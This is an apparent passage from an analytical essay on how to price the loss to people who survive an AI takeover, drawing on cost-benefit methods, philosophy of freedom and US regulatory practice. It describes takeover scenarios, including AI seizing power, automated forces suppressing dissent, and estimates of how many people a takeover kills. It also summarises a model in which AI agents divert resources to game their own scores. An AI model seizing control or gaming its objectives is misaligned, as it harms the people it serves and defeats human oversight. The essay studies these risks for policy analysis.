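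Ian Turner, another participant in the discussion of Kulveit's work, asked what people could offer in trade once machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that people could live on the land, businesses and shares they owned, just as retired people live comfortably on savings, investments and government support. Turner replied that superintelligent AI would probably also manage capital better, and so would end up owning all of it.

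People can grow much richer even as their share of the world's wealth shrinks, much as in Barnett's picture. Suppose humans and AI systems each start with half the world's capital and reinvest everything, with humans earning 5% a year and AI systems 10%. After a century, humans own less than 1% of the total, but their holdings are about 130 times as large as at the start. The calculation leaves out the price of land and energy, which AI systems might bid up, and it assumes that someone keeps enforcing people's property rights.

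### Whether humans would fare like the aristocrats

In this comparison, humans are the aristocrats and AI systems are the commoners, who gained the most from the change. Barnett also counts the AI systems' gains, because these systems may turn out to have interests that matter morally. Counting only people alive today excludes those gains and leaves the narrower claim that the old elite did not suffer much.

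There were particular reasons aristocrats could fare well after losing power. The people who gained power were human, so they needed the same air, food and climate. An aristocrat could invest in a factory or marry into a family that owned one. The law also continued to protect the old elite. Elites that lost this protection fared much worse. Russian aristocrats lost their estates after 1917, and many fled or were killed.

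Barnett expects the law to protect humans too. He points out that any individual today is extremely weak compared with everyone else combined, yet most people don't live in fear that the rest of society will rob or kill them. But the people who uphold the law are also weak as individuals and want the same protection. AI systems might need rules among themselves without needing those rules to cover humans. Turner asks whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept people out of their habitats.

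Kulveit's argument suggests how the protection might wear away. Governments now depend on their citizens' work and taxes, but a state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have much less reason to represent them. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* goes further and argues that humans would be unlikely to survive for long once AI systems controlled the future and a growing share of its resources.

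Bales argues that AI systems would have a self-interested reason to trade with humans rather than attack them, because war is expensive even for the winner. Humans would fight back, try to shut the attackers down and use whatever AI they still controlled, perhaps in alliance with rival AI systems. Paying people for their labour could be cheaper and safer than forcing them to work.

But this reason weakens as AI improves. A system far more capable than any human would gain little from human labour and have little to fear from human anger. It might leave people alone, especially if its goals were modest, but it would have lost one incentive not to harm them. If its goals covered the whole world and the far future, it might treat even minor human interference as a threat. The argument from trade is therefore most convincing while humans still have something to bargain with, and most of that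 is gone by the time AI systems have seized effectively all power. Barnett's case assumes that the change happens peacefully and lawfully, so it supports a low λ for a gradual loss of control much better than for a takeover.

### Whose control is lost

Survivors' losses also depend on who ruled them before. Bales notes in a footnote that a cruel human dictator losing control of society is a different case from people losing democratic control. Bostrom makes the related point that people who are old, sick, poor or downtrodden have less to lose and more to gain from a risky AI launch, so they should generally prefer an earlier one.

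If AI rule gave everyone an ordinary lifespan at a quality of 0.6, a citizen of a prosperous democracy whose life now scores 0.9 would lose a third of its value (λ = 0.33). Someone whose life under a cruel dictator now scores 0.5 would gain a fifth (λ = −0.2). In a world split evenly between the two, the average λ would be only about 0.07, even though half the population would suffer a serious loss.

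The dictator's subject may gain less than this suggests, because dictators die and their governments sometimes fall. If that person could expect to spend half of their remaining years under a better government, at a quality of 0.9, the average quality of all their remaining years would be 0.7 without the takeover. Permanent AI rule at 0.6 would then be a loss, with λ at about 0.14.

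## The view that lost control is a large cost and can be priced

A person who survives an AI takeover could lose income, security, a say in public decisions and the future they wanted for their children. On one view, these losses add up to a large share of the value of a life, and familiar methods can price them at least roughly.

### Lower living standards

Lower consumption is the easiest of these losses to price, because economists already have ways to convert it into well-being. To explain why a rich, automated economy would leave people poorer, Kulveit asks why economies and governments serve people today. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Another is that firms and states need people's work, and this need may do more than deliberate steering to keep institutions serving people.

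Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their labour. Pay for work makes up about 60% of US GDP, a share that has changed little in over a century. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. AI that could do almost all mental work would leave them few other tasks to move to. An employer who kept people on anyway would have higher costs than competitors who didn't, so goodwill could not protect wages for long. As wages fell, people would have less to spend, and firms would have less reason to make what they need.

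Governments funded by oil revenue instead of their citizens' taxes can more easily ignore their citizens, and Kulveit expects the same of governments funded by taxes on AI profits. Governments also need human soldiers and police, who limit what a government can do because they can refuse orders and will not tolerate unlimited harm to the people they come from. An automated force would have no such ties, and with good enough surveillance it could stop a protest before it began.

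Kulveit describes a gradual change, but a takeover would suddenly put people in the same position, under a ruler with little use for their labour. They would also lose the vote, which can protect people who don't work. Retired people in democracies often live fairly well, partly because politicians want their support.

Kulveit distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off through investments or state payments while their share of the economy shrinks, so the material part of λ may be zero or negative. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, or because suppliers stop making goods for customers with so little to spend. Entertainment and mood-lifting drugs might still be cheap. Kulveit compares people in this position to cattle on an industrial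 farm, which have food and shelter but no influence over the system that provides them.

A basic income paid by the government would replace lost wages, but people would then depend on the state for nearly everything while the state hardly depended on them. Life could still be comfortable, as it is in oil states such as Qatar, where citizens have little political power but high incomes. But Qatar's rulers are human, belong to the same society as their subjects and have some reason to fear a revolt, and an AI ruler might differ in all these ways.

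Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, shows how a partial loss of control can appear in an economic model as lower consumption. Firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it from the owners' work to a task that raises their own score, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The more capacity they divert, the likelier a common loss, an event that destroys part of the whole economy's output. Let *X* be the share of capacity diverted and *f* the fraction of output that people keep after a common loss. In Pinter's main illustration,

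consumption without a common loss = (1 − *X*)^0.2

consumption after a common loss = *f* × (1 − *X*)^0.2

where 1 is output when the agents divert nothing. With identical settings, the economy can settle at 3% diversion or at 87%. At 3%, output is less than 1% below its maximum and the chance of a common loss is about 14%. At 87%, output is a third lower and a common loss is almost certain. High diversion can sustain itself because a common loss would destroy the firm's profits but not the agent's score, so an agent that expects one has less reason to do useful work.

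Pinter chose these settings to show that both outcomes are possible even when *f* is only 1%. To gauge realistic magnitudes, he asked several AI models for estimates. Their central answers implied a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of a common loss that would leave people with 80% to 90% of their income. The models also supplied 36 scenarios, two of which had far higher chances, about 68% and 83%. Language models' opinions are weak evidence about the danger of AI, but the size of the loss can still serve as an example.

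If people lost that income permanently, which goes beyond the model, the logarithmic formula given earlier would put λ between 0.04 and 0.07 for someone who consumes 20 times the minimum needed to survive. If that person kept only 1% of their income, they would have a fifth of that minimum, and the loss would mostly belong in the fatality share *d*.

People in Pinter's model still own the firms and receive all wages and profits, so the model describes costly misbehaviour by AI systems rather than a takeover. Falling wages also limit diversion, because when agents do less useful work, firms want fewer workers, wages drop, and the remaining useful work becomes more profitable. That effect depends on firms still needing human workers, a need Kulveit expects to end. People's well-being in the model depends only on consumption, so AI rule that left consumption unchanged would make nobody in it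 worse off.

### Living at another's discretion

If a takeover left everyone's consumption unchanged and the AI treated people well, they would still depend on its continuing to do so. If it found a better use for their farmland, they could not vote it out, sue it or move to another country. Some philosophers regard such dependence as a wrong in itself, but it also makes people worse off in ordinary welfare terms.

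Part of that loss is the risk of worse treatment later. Suppose life under the AI is as good as life today (quality 1), but each year carries a 1% chance of a permanent change to harsh treatment (quality 0.2). Over 40 years, the chance of harsh treatment is about one in three. On average, people would spend about 82% of those years at quality 1 and the rest at 0.2, so the average quality would be about 0.86 and λ would be about 0.14. A survey that described only the good years would miss this loss. But democracies can also turn into dictatorships, so only the risk beyond that belongs in λ.

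Nobody knows how large the yearly risk would be. In the forum discussion of Bostrom's paper, one commenter doubts that a superior species would be kind and suggests, as evidence, that few humans have become vegan.

But farms treat animals harshly mostly because the animals are useful and few people give much weight to their suffering. Survivors with nothing to offer an AI would be safer from that kind of treatment, though not from neglect.

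The other part of the cost is fear and how it changes people's behavior. A tenant whose landlord can evict her without notice may never have to leave, but she might not plant a garden or complain about the heating. People could likewise avoid criticizing the AI or making long-term plans, even if it never punished anyone.

### Autonomy and political voice

People may also value control for its own sake, including autonomy (a say over their own work, home and relationships) and political voice (a share in decisions that bind everyone). Both also help people get other things. Voters, for example, can remove a government that lets them go hungry. But Kulveit thinks losing control would be an enormous loss even if living standards never fell, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends it had chosen.

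Whether individual survivors would be worse off for that reason depends on what welfare is. Hedonists measure it by pleasant and unpleasant experience. On their view, survivors who resented their lack of power would lose something, but those who never noticed it, or who were kept in a good mood by cheap drugs, would not.

On a desire-based theory, people are worse off when they don't get what they want, even if they never find out. Someone who wants to live in a self-governing society therefore loses under AI rule even if that rule is pleasant, while someone who has never cared about politics may lose very little. One difficulty is that a takeover could change what people want.

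The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach, which judges a life by what a person is able to do and be. Sen compares someone who is fasting with someone who is starving. Both may eat equally little, but the person who is fasting could choose to eat. Similarly, a citizen who never votes still has a choice that a survivor who cannot vote lacks. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes control over one's environment, which covers both taking part in political decisions and holding property. By that standard, a survivor who is content but cannot vote has still lost something important.

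The theories also differ in what they count in the other losses.

| Loss | Hedonist theory | Desire-based theory | Capability approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower living standards | Discomfort and missed pleasures | Goods that people want and can't get | Being less able to eat well, stay healthy or travel |
| Insecurity | Fear, and any later suffering | An unmet wish not to depend on a ruler's goodwill | Having abilities that a ruler could remove at any time |
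| Lost autonomy and political voice | Frustration, if people feel it | A loss for those who want them | A loss for everyone |
| Unmet wishes for children and humanity | Sadness or worry about the future | The unmet wish, even if the person never learns of it | Being unable to act for the future one values |

Cost-benefit analysis is closest to the desire-based theory, because willingness to pay measures how much people want something. An analyst who accepts $10 million as the value of a statistical life (VSL) because people pay at that rate for safety has no obvious reason to ignore what the same people would pay to keep their vote.

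The capability approach is harder to express as a price. Nussbaum holds that having plenty of one central capability cannot make up for lacking another, so her view fits badly with a single number such as λ. Sen leaves the weights on capabilities to public discussion, so an analyst could in principle use weights the public had agreed on.

### Wishes for children and for humanity

A cost estimate that counts only people alive today can still include what they want for others. Shulman and Thornley use the term *altruistic willingness to pay* for what people would spend to uphold their moral commitments, including commitments to future generations. They follow the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argue that people lose welfare when such commitments are compromised. This is true by definition under desire-based theories of welfare. Under other theories, the bad feelings that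 result can usually be counted as a loss.

US law has some precedents. The Department of Justice has counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. In 1989, an appeals court struck down a government measure of environmental damage because it left out the value people place on wilderness they may never visit.

Shulman and Thornley's main example is a system of refuges in which a few people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. Refuges would save only a small portion of the people alive today, so they have little value in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But if Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each for refuges, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on them.

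An analyst could value self-government for later generations in the same way, from what people would pay to protect it. Suppose each person would pay $5 a year for ten years for a measure that lowered the chance of permanent disempowerment by one in 1,000. The implied value of avoiding disempowerment altogether is $50,000 per person ($50 / 0.001). Dividing that by a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million adds 0.005 to λ. The $5 is an assumption, and at $100 a year the addition would be 0.1.

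Surveys might not settle which amount is closer, because people's views about the far future change with how the question is asked. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

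Bostrom does his calculation in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). In the forum discussion of his paper, Jan Kulveit objects that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and want the world not to end. A sum of QALYs leaves out these wishes, though it includes the children's own well-being. Kulveit says this treats the decision about risky surgery as one for a social planner and leaves out the patient's preferences.

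Bostrom agrees that people have such wishes, and says he is examining one element of a complicated ethical question at a time. He argues that concern for relatives may roughly cancel out, since an old person might want superintelligence launched later for a grandchild's sake, and a young person might want it launched sooner to help a parent who will soon die. He thinks the wish for the world not to end belongs in a different analysis.

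The cancelling applies to the question of when to launch, but not to how much people would lose in a takeover. A takeover would end human control for grandparents and grandchildren alike, and few people would want that for either. Their concern for each other would therefore add to the loss.

Participants in the discussion also disagree about how much people care about humanity's future. One points to falling birth rates as evidence that most people care mainly about relatives who are already alive. Another answers that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and hundreds of years ahead for nuclear waste. Bostrom replies that governments spend much less on these than on amenities for the current population. The evidence on both sides is consistent with people caring about humanity's future, but less than they care about themselves and their families.

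Economists also worry that adding altruism to a cost-benefit analysis counts the same benefit twice. *Estimating An Altruism Adjusted Measure of the Value of a Statistical Life* summarises a 1982 result by the economist Theodore Bergstrom, who showed that no adjustment is needed when altruism is "pure", meaning that people care about others' overall well-being.

Suppose a safety measure costs Peter and Paul $100 each and is worth $80 to each of them. Each values a dollar's gain to the other at 50 cents. An analyst who adds Peter's concern for Paul's safety gets a benefit of $80 + $40 = $120 per person and approves the measure. But Peter also minds that Paul has to pay $100, which adds $50 to Peter's own cost. The full cost is $150 per person, so the measure leaves each man $30 worse off.

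The answer changes if Peter cares about Paul's safety but not Paul's money. Peter then does not mind that Paul has to pay, and the measure is worth $20 to each of them. *The Value of Human Life* argues that government agencies overlook this safety-focused altruism when they value lives.

If a parent worried about AI rule only wants her living child to do well, her concern adds nothing new, because the child's own λ already includes the loss. If she wants her child to be free even though the child would be equally happy otherwise, the analyst can count that wish separately. Concern for people not yet born is simpler to include, because a present-generation sum gives them no λ of their own, so nothing is counted twice. Shulman and Thornley also point out that future generations will not pay for what people fund today, so there are no costs to them to set against the benefits. This would not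 hold if the government borrowed the money and left later taxpayers to repay it.

### Building a price

To price lost control, an analyst first has to describe what life would be like after it. "Losing control to AI" is too vague, since respondents could imagine anything from a comfortable retirement to a prison camp. A usable description covers income, health care, work, what the AI forbids and how it treats people who object. It also covers how likely that treatment is to change and what happens to later generations. Kulveit's relative and absolute disempowerment would need separate descriptions, each with its own probability. Respondents also need a description of life without a takeover, so that everyone makes the same comparison.

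The next step is to find out how bad people think life under AI rule would be. In a time trade-off, they choose between 40 years under AI rule and a shorter life with the freedom they have now. Someone who finds 32 free years equally good gives AI rule a quality weight of 32/40, or 0.8. In a standard gamble, people state the highest risk of immediate death they would accept to avoid AI rule. An answer of 20% also gives a weight of 0.8.

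A medical study that Bostrom cites shows how these answers can mislead. More than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. They therefore valued a year of their current lives at 11/12 (about 0.92) or more of a year in excellent health. People who made decisions on the patients' behalf expected them to give up more time than they would. Nobody has lived under permanent AI rule, so respondents would also be judging it from outside and might exaggerate how bad it would be.

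The analyst can also ask what share of income people would give up to avoid AI rule, or look at what they already give up for more control over their lives. Either kind of answer can then be converted into λ. For quality weights, the formula is

λ = 1 − *q*₁ / *q*₀

where *q*₀ is the quality of life without a takeover and *q*₁ is its quality under AI rule. A fall from 0.9 to 0.72, for example, gives λ = 0.2.

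Answers about income are converted to λ with the logarithmic formula used for lower consumption. By this formula, for someone who consumes 20 times the minimum, λ = 0.2 is equivalent to losing about 45% of consumption for life. The conversion helps check whether a respondent's answers are consistent. For example, a respondent might give AI rule a weight of 0.8, which implies λ = 0.2, but be willing to sacrifice only 10% of consumption to avoid it, which implies λ of about 0.04.

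Adding up separate answers about income, insecurity, political voice and later generations would probably give too high a total, because some losses would be counted twice. Someone asked about losing the vote, for example, may also imagine poverty and repression. Asking about the whole scenario at once avoids this, but it does not show which losses matter most.

Alternatively, the analyst can add the losses one at a time. Respondents first value a life with lower income, then the same life with insecurity as well, then with no political voice either, and finally with their descendants under the same rule. If λ is 0.05 after the first step and rises to 0.11, 0.17 and 0.20, the four losses contribute 0.05, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.03. The order may affect these contributions, so it should vary between groups of respondents.

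Deaths from hunger or violence belong in *d*, not λ. If the description already includes a risk of harsh treatment later, the analyst should not count it again separately. The description should also include any new wealth or better medicine under AI rule, so that λ is the net loss after those gains.

The price then follows from λ, the VSL and the probability of takeover. With λ at 0.2, which is only an illustration, a VSL of $10 million and a 1% chance of a takeover that kills no one,

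0.01 × 0.2 × $10,000,000 = $20,000 per person

A measure that lowered the chance of such a takeover by one in 1,000 would be worth $2,000 per person.

Pricing the lost QALYs directly gives a lower figure. Losing a fifth of the quality of 40 years means losing eight QALYs. At the threshold of $50,000 per QALY that US analysts often use, that loss comes to $400,000, and a 1% chance of it to $4,000. Shulman and Thornley say this threshold has no particular normative significance, and that updating it for inflation and income growth since 1995 would take it above $100,000. A 1% chance would then come to more than $8,000. The VSL gives a higher price because $10 million spread over 40 years is $250,000 a year.

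All these prices treat control as something people have to buy. If they are already entitled to govern themselves, the analyst should ask how much they would accept to give it up. That amount could be far higher, and some people might refuse any sum.

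## The view that no payment could make up for lost freedom

Krook (2025) argues in *When Autonomy Breaks* that no reward can adequately compensate for the harm of losing autonomy. He uses "autonomy" to mean the ability to steer one's own life by one's own motives, free of outside control.

The AI in Krook's essay acts in everyone's best interests. People hand it more and more decisions because it decides better than they do, until it becomes something like a court-appointed guardian for all of humanity. They can then decide for themselves only by accepting worse results. People lose control gradually here rather than in a takeover, but the essay is a useful test case because the AI treats them as well as it can.

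### The happy slave and the kind master

In the 1850s, defenders of American slavery such as George Fitzhugh and the politician James Henry Hammond claimed that slaves were happy. Slaveholders argued that food and shelter made up for the loss of freedom. Krook answers that a captive's apparent happiness isn't real. He cites Frederick Douglass, who escaped slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy.

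That is a good answer to Fitzhugh, but it doesn't show that nothing could compensate for lost freedom. If enslaved people were miserable, even someone who counted only pleasure and pain would condemn slavery. The harder case is a person who really is content but has still lost something that comfort can't replace. Krook describes this loss only briefly, saying that the person no longer decides what to value, whom to love or how to think.

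The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are free when they are not subject to anyone else's will, even a benevolent one. He calls this freedom as non-domination. In an interview with Persuasion, he traces the idea to ancient Rome, where the standard illustration was a slave with a kind master. The slave may spend the day as he likes, but only because the master lets him, so he is still unfree.

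Theorists disagree about exactly what domination is, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the shared core of their accounts as unconstrained and unjust power to control other people or the conditions in which they act. An AI that had seized effectively all power would be unconstrained, however well it behaved.

On Pettit's view, then, dependence is bad for people, apart from the risk of worse treatment and the fear of it. Even an AI ruler that was certain to stay kind forever would dominate everyone. But the theory gives no measure of how bad that is compared with poverty or illness. Pettit has treated non-domination as a goal for governments to promote, which allows them to accept a little more domination in one place to get much less of it elsewhere.

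### An infinite loss

The claim that no payment could make up for lost freedom can mean three things. It can mean that the loss is infinitely bad, which would make the survivor's loss share λ infinite. It can mean that freedom and money have no common scale, so λ has no definite value. Or it can mean that taking people's freedom violates a right, which could be true even if λ were small or negative.

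If λ were infinite, any cut in the risk of takeover would justify any sacrifice, and the break-even probability would be zero. The analysis could no longer rank safety measures, because halving the risk and cutting it by a billionth would both have infinite value. Hardly anyone believes that a one-in-a-billion chance of AI rule is worse than the certain death of everyone alive, but an infinite λ would imply this, since death is a finite loss on this scale.

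People do not treat liberty as infinitely valuable elsewhere either. Every large prison system holds some innocent people, a few of them for life, and voters keep it for the sake of public safety. One could reply that prisons also protect liberty, for instance by deterring kidnappers, but then there would be infinite losses with or without prisons, and comparing them would give no answer.

AI policy could run into the same problem. A government that monitored every large computer to prevent a takeover would restrict some freedoms and might use its new powers to take away others. *Virtue Analysis*, a law review article on how agencies weigh values such as dignity, lists the harm that policies themselves do to those values as an unresolved issue.

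### Paying to keep freedom and being paid to lose it

A loss can be finite even if no payment could make up for it. Willingness to pay is limited by what a person has, but willingness to accept has no limit, so someone with $500,000 can turn down $500 million. This difference rarely matters for things that money can replace. The owner of a stolen bicycle will accept roughly the price of a similar one, and would have paid about the same to keep it. Compensation for something irreplaceable can only buy other things, and each extra purchase adds less to a person's life than the one before.

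The two amounts can differ widely, as in the earlier example of a person who consumes 20 times the minimum needed to survive. Under the logarithmic formula, she would give up 45% of her consumption to avoid AI rule that reduced the value of her life by a fifth (λ = 0.2), and would accept that rule in return for 82% more consumption.

Now suppose that extra consumption adds little once a person is comfortable, and that well-being is 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of the minimum. Her well-being today is 0.95, and it would stay below 1 however rich she became, so more money could add at most 0.05. AI rule would take away 0.19, so no payment could make up for it. She would give up to 79% of her consumption to avoid it.

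| Loss of λ = 0.2 | Most she would give up to avoid it | Least extra consumption she would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Certain, logarithmic formula | 45% | 82% |
| Certain, 1 − 1/*c* | 79% | No amount is enough |
| 1% chance, logarithmic formula | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% chance, 1 − 1/*c* | 3.7% | 4.0% |

With the second formula, no payment is enough once λ exceeds about 0.05, so Krook's claim could be literally true of a loss only about a twentieth as bad as death. The same woman would accept a 1% chance of the larger loss in return for 4% more consumption. A person can therefore consistently refuse every offer for their freedom and still take small risks with it.

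When the chance of loss is small, the amount people will pay to avoid it is nearly the same as the amount they will accept to bear it. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, reports a similar pattern for small risks of death, where the two amounts do not appear to differ. Most AI safety measures remove only a small part of the risk, so the choice of amount may matter little when valuing them, though it matters a great deal when someone proposes a large gamble.

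Willingness to accept is the better measure when an AI developer risks other people's self-government without asking them, because self-government is something they already have. Willingness to pay is suitable when voters are deciding how much of their own money to spend on protection.

### Values with no common scale

Suppose someone can't say whether AI rule plus $5 million would be better or worse than her present life. If the two were equal, an extra $1,000 would make AI rule the better option, but she probably still couldn't say which was better. Some philosophers conclude that neither option is better and that the two are not equal. Others think she just doesn't know how they compare.

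In both cases, an analyst would do better to use a range for λ than a single number. If any value from 0.05 to 0.5 is defensible, a safety measure that is worthwhile at 0.05 is worthwhile across the whole range, and one that is not worthwhile at 0.5 is not worthwhile anywhere in it. The lack of a common scale prevents an answer only for measures that are worthwhile at some values in the range and not at others.

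Sunstein accepts that people value different goods in different ways. He gives the example of a last holiday with a dying spouse, where explicit calculation would be hard to reconcile with love. But people still decide how much to spend on safety, leisure and their children, and a government that protects dignity spends a particular amount on it whether or not officials discuss the trade-off.

Bayefsky, in *Dignity as a value in agency cost-benefit analysis*, agrees that agencies should weigh dignity against costs but opposes putting a price on it. She thinks any price gives dignity the "wrong kind of value". One objection is that an agency that spends $100 million to protect dignity has implicitly valued it at $100 million or more. She answers that leaving dignity unpriced allows for a moral remainder. A buyer who pays the market price owes nothing further, but a government that gives up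 on protecting dignity because of the cost has lost something with no exact equivalent in money. This matters more for how a government should regard its decision, and perhaps for what it owes people afterwards, than for which decision it should make.

She also points out that dignity is hard to separate from other goods. A federal analysis of disability access concluded that a type of bathroom was worth its cost if users valued "safety, independence, and the avoidance of stigma and humiliation" at just under five cents a visit. Even if users would pay more than that, nobody could tell how much of the amount was for dignity rather than safety or independence.

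Rowell argues in *Partial Valuation in Cost Benefit Analysis* (2014) that refusing to price such goods at all is not a reasonable solution. People do pay to protect things they consider incommensurable with money, such as a child's life, and those payments capture part of the value. Bayefsky replies that refusing to name a price is different from being willing to spend nothing. That is right about people's attitudes, but a good with no price still adds nothing to the total in a cost-benefit analysis, as with the deaths that the EPA no longer prices.

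### How US agencies count dignity

President Obama's Executive Order 13563, issued in 2011, directs agencies to quantify costs and benefits as accurately as they can, but also lets them consider values that are hard or impossible to quantify, including "equity, human dignity, fairness, and distributive impacts". Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations from 2009 to 2012, says the mention of human dignity was entirely new. Eric Posner writes in *Dignity as a Value in Cost-Benefit Analysis by Rachel Bayefsky* that many commentators worried or hoped that the mention of dignity would let through expensive rules that failed the usual cost-benefit test.

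The usual way to handle a rule's unpriced benefit is break-even analysis, which means working out how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost. Sunstein thinks this can be little more than a hunch. He suggests that agencies look for upper and lower bounds on the benefit, or compare it with harms that already have a price. If neither is possible, he suggests they say what information is missing and under what conditions the rule would be justified.

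He describes a 2014 rule that required rear-view cameras in cars. On most reasonable assumptions, the benefits that had been given a dollar value were at least $200 million less than the rule's costs. The Department of Transportation justified the rule partly by the suffering of parents who run over their own children, but never calculated how much the remaining benefits had to be worth to make up the difference.

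The Department of Justice's *Prison Rape Elimination Act Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2012) gives two values per adult victim for the gravest category of abuse. The willingness-to-pay figure for preventing it, $310,000, comes from a survey that asked households how much they would pay to reduce crime in their community by a tenth. The willingness-to-accept figure, $480,000, combines the cost of care with an amount for suffering based largely on jury awards. Neither figure is based on what victims would have accepted, so the difference between them is only a rough guide to the gap between what people would pay to prevent abuse and what they would accept as compensation for it.

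Full compliance with the rule would cost $468.5 million a year. To break even, the rule would have to reduce the number of victims by 1,671 a year at the higher value or 2,228 at the lower one. The department estimated that more than 209,400 people were victims in 2008, so a reduction of around 1% would be enough.

One organisation asked the department to double its willingness-to-pay figure because a government has a special duty to people in its custody. The department agreed that prison rape has a constitutional dimension that other rape lacks, but saw no evidence for any particular increase. The constitutional right therefore added nothing to the total, although the department called such values "paramount". Leaving it out did little harm because the priced benefits justified the rule by themselves. Preventing a takeover that killed nobody and left incomes unchanged might have no such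 benefits.

The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling thought the department should not have attempted the calculation at all. LPE Project's *The Limits of the Cost-Benefit Worldview* cites her remark that with this rule, cost-benefit analysis "jumps the shark".

Break-even analysis can be less offensive than direct pricing, because officials only have to decide whether a loss exceeds some threshold. Suppose a measure costs $100 per person and lowers the chance of a nonlethal takeover by one in 1,000. With a VSL of $10 million, it breaks even if λ is 0.01, which is between a minor injury (0.003) and a moderate one (0.047) on the Department of Transportation's scale. An official who refused to price freedom could still approve the measure by judging that permanent AI rule is at least as bad as a moderate injury.

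An upper bound is harder to find. Sunstein suggests that the VSL could be an upper bound for some harms short of death, which would cap λ at 1. That cap isn't reliable here, because someone who would rather die than live as a slave puts λ above 1. Sunstein also doubts that break-even analysis helps much with decisions that would transform people's values, and a takeover might do that.

### The rules in force in 2026

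The main requirements were still in place in 2026. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the White House budget office withdrew its 2023 guidance on regulatory analysis in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version. That version tells agencies to do break-even analysis when unquantified effects are likely to be important. It describes willingness to pay as easier to measure but allows willingness to accept as a valid alternative.

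The administration has also left Executive Order 12866 in effect, according to the Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*. That 1993 order requires agencies to consider important effects that are difficult to quantify, so the legal basis for considering unpriced values doesn't depend on the 2011 order alone. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026) reports that two tax specialists were still arguing in November 2026 that tax rules should be exempt from the White House's cost-benefit requirements.

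However, a new rule to protect human control would face another obstacle. Executive Order 14192, signed in January 2025, requires agencies to identify ten existing rules to repeal for each new one. It also requires them to estimate the total costs or savings of each change (Federal Register, 2025). The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* counted 59 significant deregulatory actions and 28 regulatory ones in the first half of 2026. These orders apply to agencies, and Congress can fund AI safety work without any such analysis.

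Posner and Sunstein argue in *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis* that an agency that ignores people's moral commitments altogether may be acting arbitrarily, which US administrative law forbids.

### A wrong whatever the balance

A burglar who leaves behind more money than he takes has still wronged the owner. Sunstein makes a similar argument about disability law. Suppose people in wheelchairs would each pay $200 a year for independent access to public bathrooms. It would make little sense for the government to charge them for that access, because the law is meant to protect them from discrimination whether or not they would pay.

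If people have a right to govern themselves, a takeover could wrong them even if it left them better off on average. Gains to people now living under cruel dictators might make the average λ negative, but nobody would have asked them or the citizens of democracies for consent. The citizens of democracies would also have lost their self-government, and other people's gains would not justify that loss to them.

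But having a right does not settle how much a government should spend to protect it. People have a right not to be murdered, yet governments limit police budgets. Nor can every small risk of violating a right count as a violation, because then driving a car would violate other people's rights. A defender of the right therefore has to say how large a risk one person may impose on others, and what counts as their permission. A vote in parliament is weaker permission than everyone's individual consent, but it can be obtained. A company that took a 5% risk of permanently ending self-government would need some such permission, even if it had good reason to expect that everyone would end up richer.

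## How many people would survive a takeover, and in what condition

The views described so far differ on λ, the loss to someone who lives through a takeover. This difference matters less as the fatality share *d* rises. If λ is 0.2 and a takeover kills 1% of people, survivors' losses make up about 95% of the total harm. They make up 17% if it kills half of humanity, and about 2% if it kills 89%. Someone who expects nearly everyone to die can therefore skip the argument about what freedom is worth.

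Nobody has data on *d*. A few people have published guesses, mostly in forum posts and the replies to them.

### Greenblatt's estimate

One of the most detailed guesses comes from Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he considers three ways a takeover could kill people, and puts the expected share of living people killed at about 50% and the chance of human extinction at about 25%. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

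The first is industrial expansion. An AI with effectively all power and no reason to keep people alive would probably kill them as a by-product of growth, for instance by boiling the oceans with waste heat. But Greenblatt thinks sparing them would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and the AI would lose less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually gather from space. He gives an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to accept that loss, and a 20% chance that such a motive would fail to protect people anyway, perhaps because rival AI systems were racing each other. Together, these estimates give people about a 70% chance of being safe from expansion (0.85 × 0.8). After adjusting for AI systems with stronger motives to spare people, or with no wish to grow quickly, he arrives at a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including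 a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

The second is the takeover itself. Killing people might help an AI win or hold on to power, and a small motive to spare them would not outweigh that. In cases where expansion has not already killed everyone, Greenblatt guesses that the takeover kills 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. Weaker AI systems could be deadlier in a takeover because humans would pose more of a threat to them.

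The third is an AI that actively wants people dead, or wants to do something equivalent to killing them, perhaps because of odd preferences it picked up in training. He estimates an 8% chance that this kills many people and a 4% chance that it kills everyone.

The three chances of extinction come to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, he thinks about 35% of people die, so

*d* ≈ 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

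This figure could be slightly too high for people alive today, because Greenblatt counts any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years. If the last humans died 200 years after the takeover, most people alive today might already have died of old age, yet the formula would count all of them as killed.

### When a living person counts as dead

Greenblatt also counts people as dead if their bodies survive but an AI alters their minds without their informed consent, in a way that they would have considered as bad as death or that leaves them with wildly different preferences. His example is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it.

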